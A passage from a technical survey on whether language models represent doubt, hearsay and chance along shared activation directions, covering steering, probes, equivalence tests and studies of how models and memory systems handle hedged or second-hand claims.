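$N$ is the set of neutral sentences, and $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $p_T$ departs from $p_0$ and is zero when they are identical. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at a small fixed value of $K$, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 depending on the model and concept.

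For small doses, $K$ grows with the square of the dose, while the steering effect grows in proportion to the dose. Suppose that at 10% of the activation's length, doubt raises its own outcome by 1.0 with a $K$ of 0.004, and hearsay raises its own by 0.8 with a $K$ of 0.001. Doubt looks stronger at equal length. Halving the doubt dose equalizes the side effects by lowering doubt's $K$ to 0.001, but it also reduces doubt's effect to about 0.5, which makes hearsay look stronger. Both comparisons are worth reporting because they rank the two categories differently.

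Ratios within a row are less sensitive to the choice of dose. If steering with doubt moves hearsay half as much as it moves doubt at one small dose, the ratio should be the same at another. This stops holding at large doses, when an answer's probability nears 0 or 1 or the text deteriorates, so the researcher should measure the effects at several doses and focus on the range where they grow in proportion to the dose.

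### Separating the effect from hedging and damage

The effect of steering needs to be compared with that of random vectors, because these may also change a model's answers. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown", a direction based on whether a model could answer a trivia question correctly in several attempts. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, this raised the share replaced by an abstention by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. The "unknown" direction clearly has a larger effect, but almost any disturbance can easily change answers that were already close to changing.

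The effect matrix should also include rows for random directions, the padding contrast, a contrast between two topics, and the "less likely" direction from the regression on ratings. If the "less likely" row resembles the doubt, hearsay and chance rows, those three may have common effects because they all imply that a claim is less likely.

Extra columns for control questions can detect general hedging and damage. One question could ask about an unrelated fact, such as how many days are in a week. If steering with doubt makes the model hedge on this too, it has made the model hedge in general and may not have changed how the model reads the speaker. Another question could ask which day the bridge will close. If the model no longer answers "Friday", it has lost information from the sentence. Reversed questions, such as "Is the speaker certain?", can show whether steering only makes "yes" more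 likely.

Liu's experiments show why these checks matter. Steering with the direction shared by all kinds of wrong answer lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. In reruns of three conditions, steering changed 38% to 56% of the multiple-choice answers, but the new answers were wrong more often than right and tended to favour one option. In an effect matrix without control questions, such a vector could appear to have strong effects in every column. Liu successfully steered refusal with the same code, so a programming error is unlikely to explain why steering failed to correct answers.

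Another check is to steer with both signs. An effect that follows the direction should reverse when the researcher subtracts the vector, whereas damage should look much the same either way:

$$\text{directional part} = \frac{E(\alpha) - E(-\alpha)}{2}, \qquad \text{common part} = \frac{E(\alpha) + E(-\alpha)}{2}$$

If adding the doubt vector raises the outcome by 1.2 and subtracting it lowers the outcome by 0.8, the directional part is 1.0 and the common part is 0.2. This split works best on sentences that express moderate certainty, because a plain assertion may leave little room for the speaker to seem more certain.

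### A direction for verbal uncertainty

The best-known steering result on uncertainty comes from *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions and to hedge when unsure. A larger Llama model scored how decisive each answer sounded. The researchers then subtracted the mean activation for the questions with the least hedged answers from the mean for those with the most hedged answers. They read the activations at the last token of the question, before the model started to answer.

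Adding this direction at every token made the answers more hedged, subtracting it made them less hedged, and larger steering strengths had larger effects. Steering affected Qwen much less than the other two models, which Ji and colleagues attribute to Qwen's larger activations. Directions from three question sets had high cosine similarity with each other from the middle layers onward, and the TriviaQA direction also changed hedging on the other two sets.

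They used the direction to reduce confident errors, which are wrong answers stated without hedging. Their method steers only when a detector predicts such an error, and the amount of steering depends on how much the model's sampled answers disagree. The table shows the percentage of the Llama model's answers that were confident errors.

| Questions | No steering | Random vectors | TriviaQA direction | Direction from the same set |
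|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3 | 20.1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| NQ-Open | 40.2 | 35.2 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| PopQA | 33.7 | 28.8 | 22.4 | 21.6 |

The direction works almost as well on new questions. But random vectors also produce a surprising share of the benefit, including about three quarters of it on TriviaQA. The hedging score distinguishes the direction from random vectors more clearly. On NQ-Open, the average uncertainty expressed in wrong answers rose from 0.37 to 0.54 with the TriviaQA direction, but only to 0.38 with random vectors.

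Ji and colleagues show that one direction can change verbal uncertainty. They conclude that a single direction governs it, but their results don't rule out that other directions can change it too. Their measure also combines different behaviours. In the scoring instructions, "I don't know" gets the lowest possible score for decisiveness, and an answer that names two possible episodes of a television series scores lower than one that names a single episode with "I'm not really sure". On average, the Llama model's refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9% of answers, so part of the effect was refusal rather than hedging.

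Ji and colleagues also define verbal uncertainty as one minus the implied probability, which is the probability that a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer. Their direction could therefore be the "less likely" direction described earlier. It may also be something else, since it comes from activations at the end of questions that the model found hard or easy. They did not measure whether the model names another source or describes an event as random, and they leave how models represent uncertainty with different causes to future work.

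### Boosting twenty features

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) comes closer to an effect matrix by measuring three outcomes of the same intervention. Qwen3-4B was given short stories, such as one in which a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not in the white one. When asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should answer that it "might" be. In other versions of the task, it should answer "I don't know" or give a confidence score below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. The model was wrongly certain in 14% of the uncertain stories in the "might" version, 27% in the "I don't know" version and 80% in the confidence score version.

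The researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that approximate part of a layer's computation using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They selected 20 features that were more active in uncertain stories and pushed the model towards "might" or "could". Then they multiplied the activity of these features in the stories the model had got wrong.

| Form of the answer | Errors before boosting | Errors corrected |
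|---|---|---|
| "Might" or "could" | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Confidence score | 241 | 1 |

The first result partly follows from how the researchers chose the features. The second is better evidence of a more general effect, because "I don't know" contains neither of the words they used to choose them. Suppressing the same features in stories that the model had answered correctly reduced its accuracy from 99% to zero, while suppressing random features had no effect. Suppressing the top 20 features for certainty didn't make the model less certain. Mazzaccara and colleagues take this to mean that certainty is the model's default and that a small group of features overrides it.

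The failure with confidence scores is harder to interpret. In these errors, the model gave the score 5 an average probability of 0.95, and boosting the features lowered the expected score slightly without changing the answer. The features may affect the score too weakly to overcome such a strong preference, or the score may depend mostly on other information. Counting corrected errors cannot distinguish these explanations, which is a good reason to use log-odds in the effect matrix.

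The features also had some effect in other settings. Boosting them in translated versions of the uncertain stories raised accuracy from 43.9% to 57.2% in Italian and from 64.1% to 70.6% in Chinese. That corrects about 24% and 18% of the errors, compared with 94% in English. The researchers also used questions based on Lepori and colleagues' plausibility data, such as "Could someone start a fire using kindling?". Boosting moved some answers from "somewhat certain" to less certain categories. The shift was small and levelled off immediately for probable events, but for improbable events it grew as the boost got stronger.

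This plausibility task is the closest either study comes to testing chance, but like the others, it measures how certain the model sounds. The pencil's location in the stories is fixed but unknown, so the original features concern missing knowledge. Neither experiment includes hearsay, and all of these results come from one small model.

### A general direction that steers the wrong way

Ying and colleagues found that a direction that detects truth in many settings is not the best one for steering. They used Stratified INLP to obtain a general truth direction and specific directions for 14 domains, and added each to the output of one layer of an 8B Llama model. They tested the directions on 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how much the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities changed.

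The specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small. The first raises the odds of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by about 5%, and the second lowers them by about 7%. Both effects were larger on questions where the model already favoured the correct answer. The direction for sycophantic lying reduced the difference even more than the general direction did.

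Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with variation related to sycophancy, which hurts on factual questions. Their other explanation, that the general direction is only a sum of specific ones, looks incomplete given the worked model. In the separate case, the joint direction for doubt, hearsay and chance is $(0,1,1,1)/\sqrt3$, and at the same dose it moves each outcome 58% as much as the category's own direction does. A sum of useful directions should therefore have a weaker effect of the same sign. The sign can reverse only if at least one of the summed directions does harm, as the sycophancy direction did.

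The model may also use a direction whose effect is negative. If the change of −0.07 is directional, steering with the opposite sign would improve the answers by about as much, and the general direction would have a larger effect than the average specific one. If both signs reduce the difference, steering along the direction merely does damage. The same check applies to a joint uncertainty direction, whose parts might have opposite effects on an outcome. Doubt could make the model less likely to rely on a claim while hearsay from an official source makes it more likely to, and their sum would then have almost no effect even though the model uses both.

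## What a positive or a negative result would justify

The transfer, angle, erasure and steering tests can give conflicting results on whether doubt, hearsay and chance share a direction, so the conclusion depends on the combination. The table applies only if each probe detects its own category in new sentences and each eraser removes its own category from their activations. If either check fails, the results may reflect a faulty probe or eraser, so they don't support a conclusion about the model.

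| Transfer | Angles | Erasing one category | Steering | Strongest justified claim | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High for every pair | Near 0° | The others become undetectable | Same effects | One shared direction accounts for the contrasts, and later layers respond to it | Test what the direction means |
| High for every pair | In between | The others stay detectable | Partly the same effects | The contrasts share a component and also have parts of their own | Measure transfer between the two remaining categories |
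| Near chance level | Near 90° | Little change | Strong effects across categories | The contrasts influence the same outputs | Correct the angles for noise, then steer with only the part of a contrast that the others lack |
| High within one pair only | Smaller within the pair | Only the partner changes | Shared effects within the pair | The pair shares a component that the third category has little or none of | Match the ratings and change the markers |
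| High for every pair | Near 0° | The others become undetectable | No effect, even within a category | A shared component exists, but nothing shows that the model uses it | Steer at other layers, doses and tokens |
| Reliably below 0.5 | Above 90° | The others are harder to detect | Partly opposite effects | The contrasts run in opposite directions along a common line | Compare the scores with implied probability |
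| Near chance level | Near 90° | Little change | Specific effects | The study found no shared linear component | Test whether any shared component is too small to matter |

High transfer can occur alongside probes that still work after erasure, as in the worked model's mixed case. Finding both rules out a single direction for doubt, hearsay and chance, provided that the eraser actually removed doubt.

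Low cosines with strong cross-steering are harder to interpret. Noise may have made the contrasts look less similar than they are, or later layers may combine separate directions into one general response, such as declining to rely on the claim. Until a further experiment distinguishes these explanations, the result justifies a conclusion only about the model's output. If later layers do combine separate directions, a monitor that probes for doubt could miss hearsay, even though both make the model behave in the same way.

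If doubt and chance group together while hearsay stands apart, the result would fit the linguists' definition of epistemic modality, but it could also come from badly matched sentences. Suppose we add the "less likely" direction to the separate case, with a shift of 1 for every 20-point drop in implied probability. If the plain assertions have an average rating of 90, the doubt and chance sentences 60, and the hearsay sentences 85, the cosine is 0.53 between doubt and chance and 0.13 between doubt and hearsay. Doubt and chance would appear to form a pair although only their lower ratings connect them. Replacing the hearsay markers with weaker ones, such as "An anonymous post claims that", would show whether the grouping remains.

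### What a positive result leaves open

If all four analyses support a common component, the finding applies only to the tested sentences, layers and models. The model may still distinguish the categories, because an activation can have both a shared part and a part that identifies the category. The component may also represent something other than uncertainty. At least three other meanings could produce the same geometry, and testing each one requires different sentences.

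| Possible meaning | Sentences to add | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is less likely | Chances of 95%, 50% and 5% | The scores rise as the chance falls |
| Nobody asserts the claim | "I dreamed that the Velmar bridge was closed"; "In the novel, the Velmar bridge is closed" | These score as high as doubt sentences |
| The claim is neither true nor false for the model | Plain assertions about real and invented places | Invented places score as high as doubt about real ones |

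The second meaning is plausible because the nine contexts that Steele and colleagues compared shared a large component, and they included dreams and paintings as well as "Possibly". A description of what a painting shows does not usually express doubt, so a component that separates all these contexts from reality may only mark claims that the text does not assert about the real world.

Work on truth provides evidence for the third meaning. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that probes should not force every statement into "true" or "false", because a model may have too little support for either label. To create such cases, they wrote statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and mixed them with true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They tested 16 models with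 about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

One study compared ordinary true/false probes with a method that trains three probes, each separating one kind of statement from the other two. This method also uses every token in the statement, whereas the ordinary probes used only the last one. The ordinary probes could abstain, since a statement counted as "neither" unless their scores clearly favoured one label. They still often labelled statements about invented places as true or false with confidence. The three-way method classified statements better and worked better on new subjects.

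Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. They measured the effective rank of the pair, which is close to 1 if the two directions lie on one line and 2 if they are at right angles. It was 1.93 for their method and 1.73 for a simpler three-way probe. They conclude that truth and falsehood do not lie on a single axis.

Part of this result may come from how the probes were trained. Suppose that true statements lie at $(1,0)$, false ones at $(-1,0)$ and invented ones at $(0,1)$. Truth and falsehood are then exact opposites, and only the invented statements lie off their axis. But the "true" direction runs from the average of the other two groups to the true statements, which gives $(1.5,-0.5)$, and the "false" direction is likewise $(-1.5,-0.5)$. Their cosine is −0.8 instead of −1. The ranks are therefore better evidence that invented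 statements lie off the true-false axis than that truth and falsehood have separate axes.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also steered with the "true" direction and found that it changed the probability of correct completions more than that of random completions. They did not report steering with the "neither" direction, so it is unclear whether models use that direction.

"Staakess is located in Marbate" expresses no doubt, even though both places are invented. A researcher can therefore vary hedging and the place's existence separately, by stating claims about real and invented places both plainly and with "I think that". If a shared direction responds to "I think that" for both kinds of place, it tracks what the sentence expresses. If it responds mainly to whether the place exists, it tracks whether the model has information about the place.

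The Velmar bridge is invented in every version of the recommended test sentences, so any effect of the unfamiliar name also appears in the plain assertion and mostly cancels in the category contrast. A marker could add to that effect, though, so the crossed test is still worth running.

### What a negative result leaves open

Transfer can fail for reasons other than separate directions. The fitted direction may be poor, as the logistic probe's is in the worked model's mixed case when the shared direction is very noisy. The test may also have had too few sentences to detect a modest overlap.

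The categories could also share a nonlinear code. For instance, a model could represent "unsettled" by moving the activation away from its usual position in any of several directions. A linear probe for one direction would not detect shifts in the others, but a small neural network might.

Success with a nonlinear probe would need careful interpretation too, because the probe could transfer well by detecting only that something in the sentence had changed. In the worked model, a detector could measure how far an activation lies from the average plain assertion. It would have an AUROC of 0.898 on doubt, hearsay and chance alike, in the shared, mixed and separate cases, because all the contrasts have the same length. The padded assertions are therefore as necessary for nonlinear probes as for linear ones.

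### Setting a bound in advance

A transfer score that does not differ significantly from 0.5 is weak evidence for separate directions, because a small or noisy test would often give the same result even if the direction were shared. An equivalence test is more useful because it checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. It requires the researcher to choose a bound before seeing the results.

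Suppose the smallest overlap of interest is a shared part that makes up 10% of each contrast's squared length. In the worked model, the cosine is then 0.1 and the transfer AUROC is $\Phi(2 \times 0.1) \approx 0.58$. An equal overlap with the opposite sign gives 0.42. The researcher runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true AUROC is at least 0.58 and one of the hypothesis that it is at most 0.42. Rejecting both at the 5% level is equivalent to the whole 90% confidence interval lying between 0.42 and 0.58.

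The width of the interval depends on the number of test sentences. If $m$ marked sentences and $n$ plain ones are all independent and the probe does not transfer, the standard error of the AUROC is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

With 80 sentences of each kind, the standard error is 0.046 and the 90% interval extends about 0.075 on either side of the estimate. With 400 of each kind, the interval extends about 0.034 on either side.

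| Sentences of each kind | Transfer AUROC | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.51 | 0.43 to 0.59 | Undecided |
| 400 | 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.54 | Any transfer is smaller than the bound |
| 400 | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.57 | Some transfer, but less than the bound |
| 400 | 0.66 | 0.63 to 0.69 | Transfer exceeds the bound |

Of the two studies with an AUROC of 0.51, only the larger one supports a negative conclusion. Real intervals will be wider than these because sentences share claims and markers, so the interval should come from the bootstrap over claims and markers.

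Jhang, for example, set 5 points as the smallest difference of interest before the main runs, which measured how far new information moved a model's probability estimates. With Qwen3-8B, introducing the information with "Someone said that" reduced the movement by 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.6. The interval lies entirely between zero and 5 points, so the effect of hearsay is reliable but smaller than the bound. For OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, the reduction was 5.4 points, with an interval from 3.9 to 7.0, so the effect could be smaller or larger than the bound.

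Jhang did not run equivalence tests and does not treat similar averages as equal. In OLMo-2-7B, information against a statement lowered its probability by an average of 25.6 points when stated directly and 25.7 when reported. Without an interval for the difference, these averages do not show that presenting the information as hearsay made no difference.

The right bound depends on what the result is for. A theoretical claim that doubt and hearsay have nothing in common requires a narrow range. Someone who wants to know whether a doubt probe can also detect rumours might treat any AUROC below 0.70 as useless, and that bound is much easier to meet.

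A probe can pass the test because its direction is poor. With enough sentences, the logistic probe from the noisy mixed case, which scores 0.534 on hearsay, would pass despite the large shared part. Equivalence should therefore hold for the noise-corrected cosine between category contrasts as well as for transfer. The opposite claim, that the categories have only a shared direction, also needs an equivalence test. After the researcher erases that direction, each category's retrained probe should score within a narrow range around 0.5.

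### Probes of the model's own uncertainty

Neither a positive nor a negative result would show how a model represents its own uncertainty, even though researchers have studied that uncertainty with similar probes and given it similar names. In an early example, *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a model is uncertain about the next token because it lacks knowledge or because many continuations are reasonable. For instance, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many.

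The true probabilities of the next token are unknown, so the researchers used a larger model as a substitute. They labelled a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's uncertainty "epistemic" when a 65-billion-parameter one was confident, and "aleatoric" when the larger model was also unsure. Linear probes on the small model's activations predicted the label with an AUROC above 0.9. Probes trained on Wikipedia articles still scored above 0.8 on computer code. The researchers trained separate probes on tokens for which the small model was about equally unsure, so that the probes couldn't succeed just by measuring how unsure it was.

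The labels are approximate, since the large model can lack knowledge too. They also describe the prediction of a word, not the meaning of a sentence. A model may confidently predict the word after "I doubt that Vänern is the largest lake in", so a direction for its own uncertainty could be unrelated to a direction for expressed doubt. The simplest test is to apply Ahdritz and colleagues' probe to the doubt, hearsay and chance sentences, and the doubt probe to the tokens in their data.

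*Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "aleatoric" in yet another sense, for medical questions that leave out necessary details, such as "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" The researchers had a language model rewrite clear exam questions as vague ones, then trained linear probes to tell the two apart from the activation at the last token of each question. The probes had AUROCs near 1 on questions from the same source and above 0.85 on questions from other sources. Most measures based on the model's output, such as the entropy of its answer, had AUROCs close to 0.5.

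When the probe flagged a question as vague, the researchers replaced it with the original clear version, as if the user had clarified it. This raised answer accuracy by an average of 9.5 percentage points across four models and three sets of questions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the probe measures only how clearly a question is worded. It does not detect when a clearly worded question rests on a false belief about the patient's condition. All the vague questions also came from the same rewriting procedure, which may have given them a common style.

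Finding that a model separates "epistemic" from "aleatoric" uncertainty about its answers would not show that it separates doubt from chance in a text. A vague question, an uncertain claim and a chance event such as tonight's wind involve different kinds of uncertainty. The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can also move. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the example of two classes that overlap when we measure only one feature but become separable when we measure a second. The same uncertainty therefore counts as irreducible if only the first feature is considered, and as missing knowledge if the second can be measured.

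A model's answers and its activations may indicate different levels of uncertainty. In one mathematical example from *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer when sampled, which suggests confidence, while the activation lies near a direction for uncertainty. Braun and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty in the output probabilities from uncertainty that the model could express in words. A study of hedged sentences measures neither kind directly.

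### Whether models act on hearsay

A monitor that reads activations can flag a hedged claim, but its usefulness also depends on what the model does with that claim. In Jhang's experiment, the effect of "Someone said that" depended on whether the information supported or opposed a statement. The table gives the average change in a statement's probability, in points.

| Model | Supporting information, stated | Supporting, reported | Opposing information, stated | Opposing, reported |
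|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +15.9 | +15.0 | −21.3 | −18.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +14.4 | +4.7 | −25.6 | −25.7 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | +25.9 | +23.3 | −24.7 | −16.5 |

In OLMo-2, adding "Someone said that" removed most of the effect of supporting information but none of the average effect of opposing information. In gpt-6.1-sol, the reduction was larger for opposing information. Jhang noticed these patterns only after seeing the results, so they need confirmation. If they hold up, a single uncertainty monitor could still flag hearsay, but its score could not predict how much the model will discount a report, because that would depend on the model and on what the report supports.

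In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) distinguish between recognising a source's reliability and using it. In their scenarios, two sources make conflicting reports. One source was right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which report it supported. They then swapped the two records and kept everything else the same. The table shows results for six of the 13 models on the 300 most closely matched scenarios.

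| Model | Recognised the more reliable source (%) | Change in choice after the swap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 |

When asked, Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the more reliable source, yet swapping the records had no effect on how often it chose either report. The swap completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's choice. These behavioural tests do not show what the activations contained. Qwen3.8-27B may have compared the records only when asked to, or it may have represented the comparison in both requests without using it to choose a report. A probe applied during the choice could distinguish these explanations.

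How much the models used reliability also depended on the prompt. When the researchers repeated the relevant facts at the end, the effect of the swap rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 in Qwen3.6-27B. Adding a rule for weighing evidence to an organised list of the same facts raised the effect by a further 39.2 and 47.2 points. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect never exceeded 0.6 points. Even a monitor that detects unreliable hearsay perfectly would therefore need a test of whether the model acts on that unreliability, repeated whenever the prompt changes substantially.

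### Hearsay and trust in Turkish

We can examine how hearsay relates to doubt more closely using Turkish past-tense verbs, because speakers choose between two endings. Grammars traditionally associate *-DI* with events the speaker witnessed and *-mIş* with events the speaker inferred or heard about.

Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, kept the information second-hand and varied only how trustworthy its source was. One sentence about the water supply began "According to the municipality's SMS alert", and another began "According to the lady next door". Seventy-five native speakers completed the final verb. When the source was less trusted, their use of *-DI* fell from 48.5% to 36.5% of responses, and their use of *-mIş* rose from 23.1% to 33.9%.

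If the endings marked only where the information came from, trust should have made no difference. The result gives some support to the view that hearsay and commitment overlap, even in a language that marks the distinction on its verbs. An overlap in a model's activations could simply reflect usage, as in English.

The ten models the researchers tested did not consistently follow the human pattern. When filling in the missing word, Gemma-3-27B-IT used *-DI* less often for less trusted sources, with its share of usable answers falling from 98.5% to 88.9%. For Orbita-v0.1, the share rose from 67.5% to 81.5%. Most of the others showed no reliable effect, and some rarely produced a usable verb. Several strongly preferred *-DI* whatever the source, so a small effect of trust could have gone unnoticed. An uncertainty monitor developed on English "reportedly" would need separate validation in Turkish,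 with the source's trustworthiness varied independently of whether the information is second-hand.

### When the markers disappear

An activation monitor can detect only markers that are still in the text. Many AI assistants remember earlier conversations by having a language model rewrite them as short facts. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, remarks such as "a user mentioned Alice was promoted". Both products turned all ten test remarks into confident statements that Alice had administrator access. A control system that stored the original wording did this to none of them.

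Once the memory reads "Alice's clearance is admin", a correct probe for expressed uncertainty should detect none. A better probe that combines doubt, hearsay and chance would not help, because the memory no longer contains that information. The monitor has to read the original conversation, or compare it with the memory when the system writes it.

Kwon also tested claims that were still marked as hearsay. The models had to decide whether to grant Alice access, and her true clearance was too low for many of the requests. Adding "a user states" to the false claim barely changed the rate of wrongly granted requests in four of five models. Adding "rumor has it" reduced the rate to zero in four of the five models and from 81% to 40% in the other. Both phrases attribute the claim to someone else, but only the second conveys much doubt. A monitor that scores all second-hand claims the same would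 miss this difference, which affected the models' decisions.

How often memories lose a claim's status also depends on the kind of text. Kwon's *Explicit, Not Longer* cites an earlier sample in which 55% of memories based on conversational hearsay lost it, compared with 7% of those based on business emails. Validating a monitor only on emails would therefore miss most of the problem.

Kwon's labelled fields store the claim, its source and its certainty separately, which reduces the loss but does not prevent it. Under tight length limits, the claim's status survived in only 30.3% of these records with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 56.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The certainty field also treats "hedged" and "rumor" as alternatives, so it cannot record that a claim is both, and it has no value for chance. A memory with separate fields for source, degree of doubt and stated probability would preserve all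 three distinctions, whether or not the model's activations share a direction for them.
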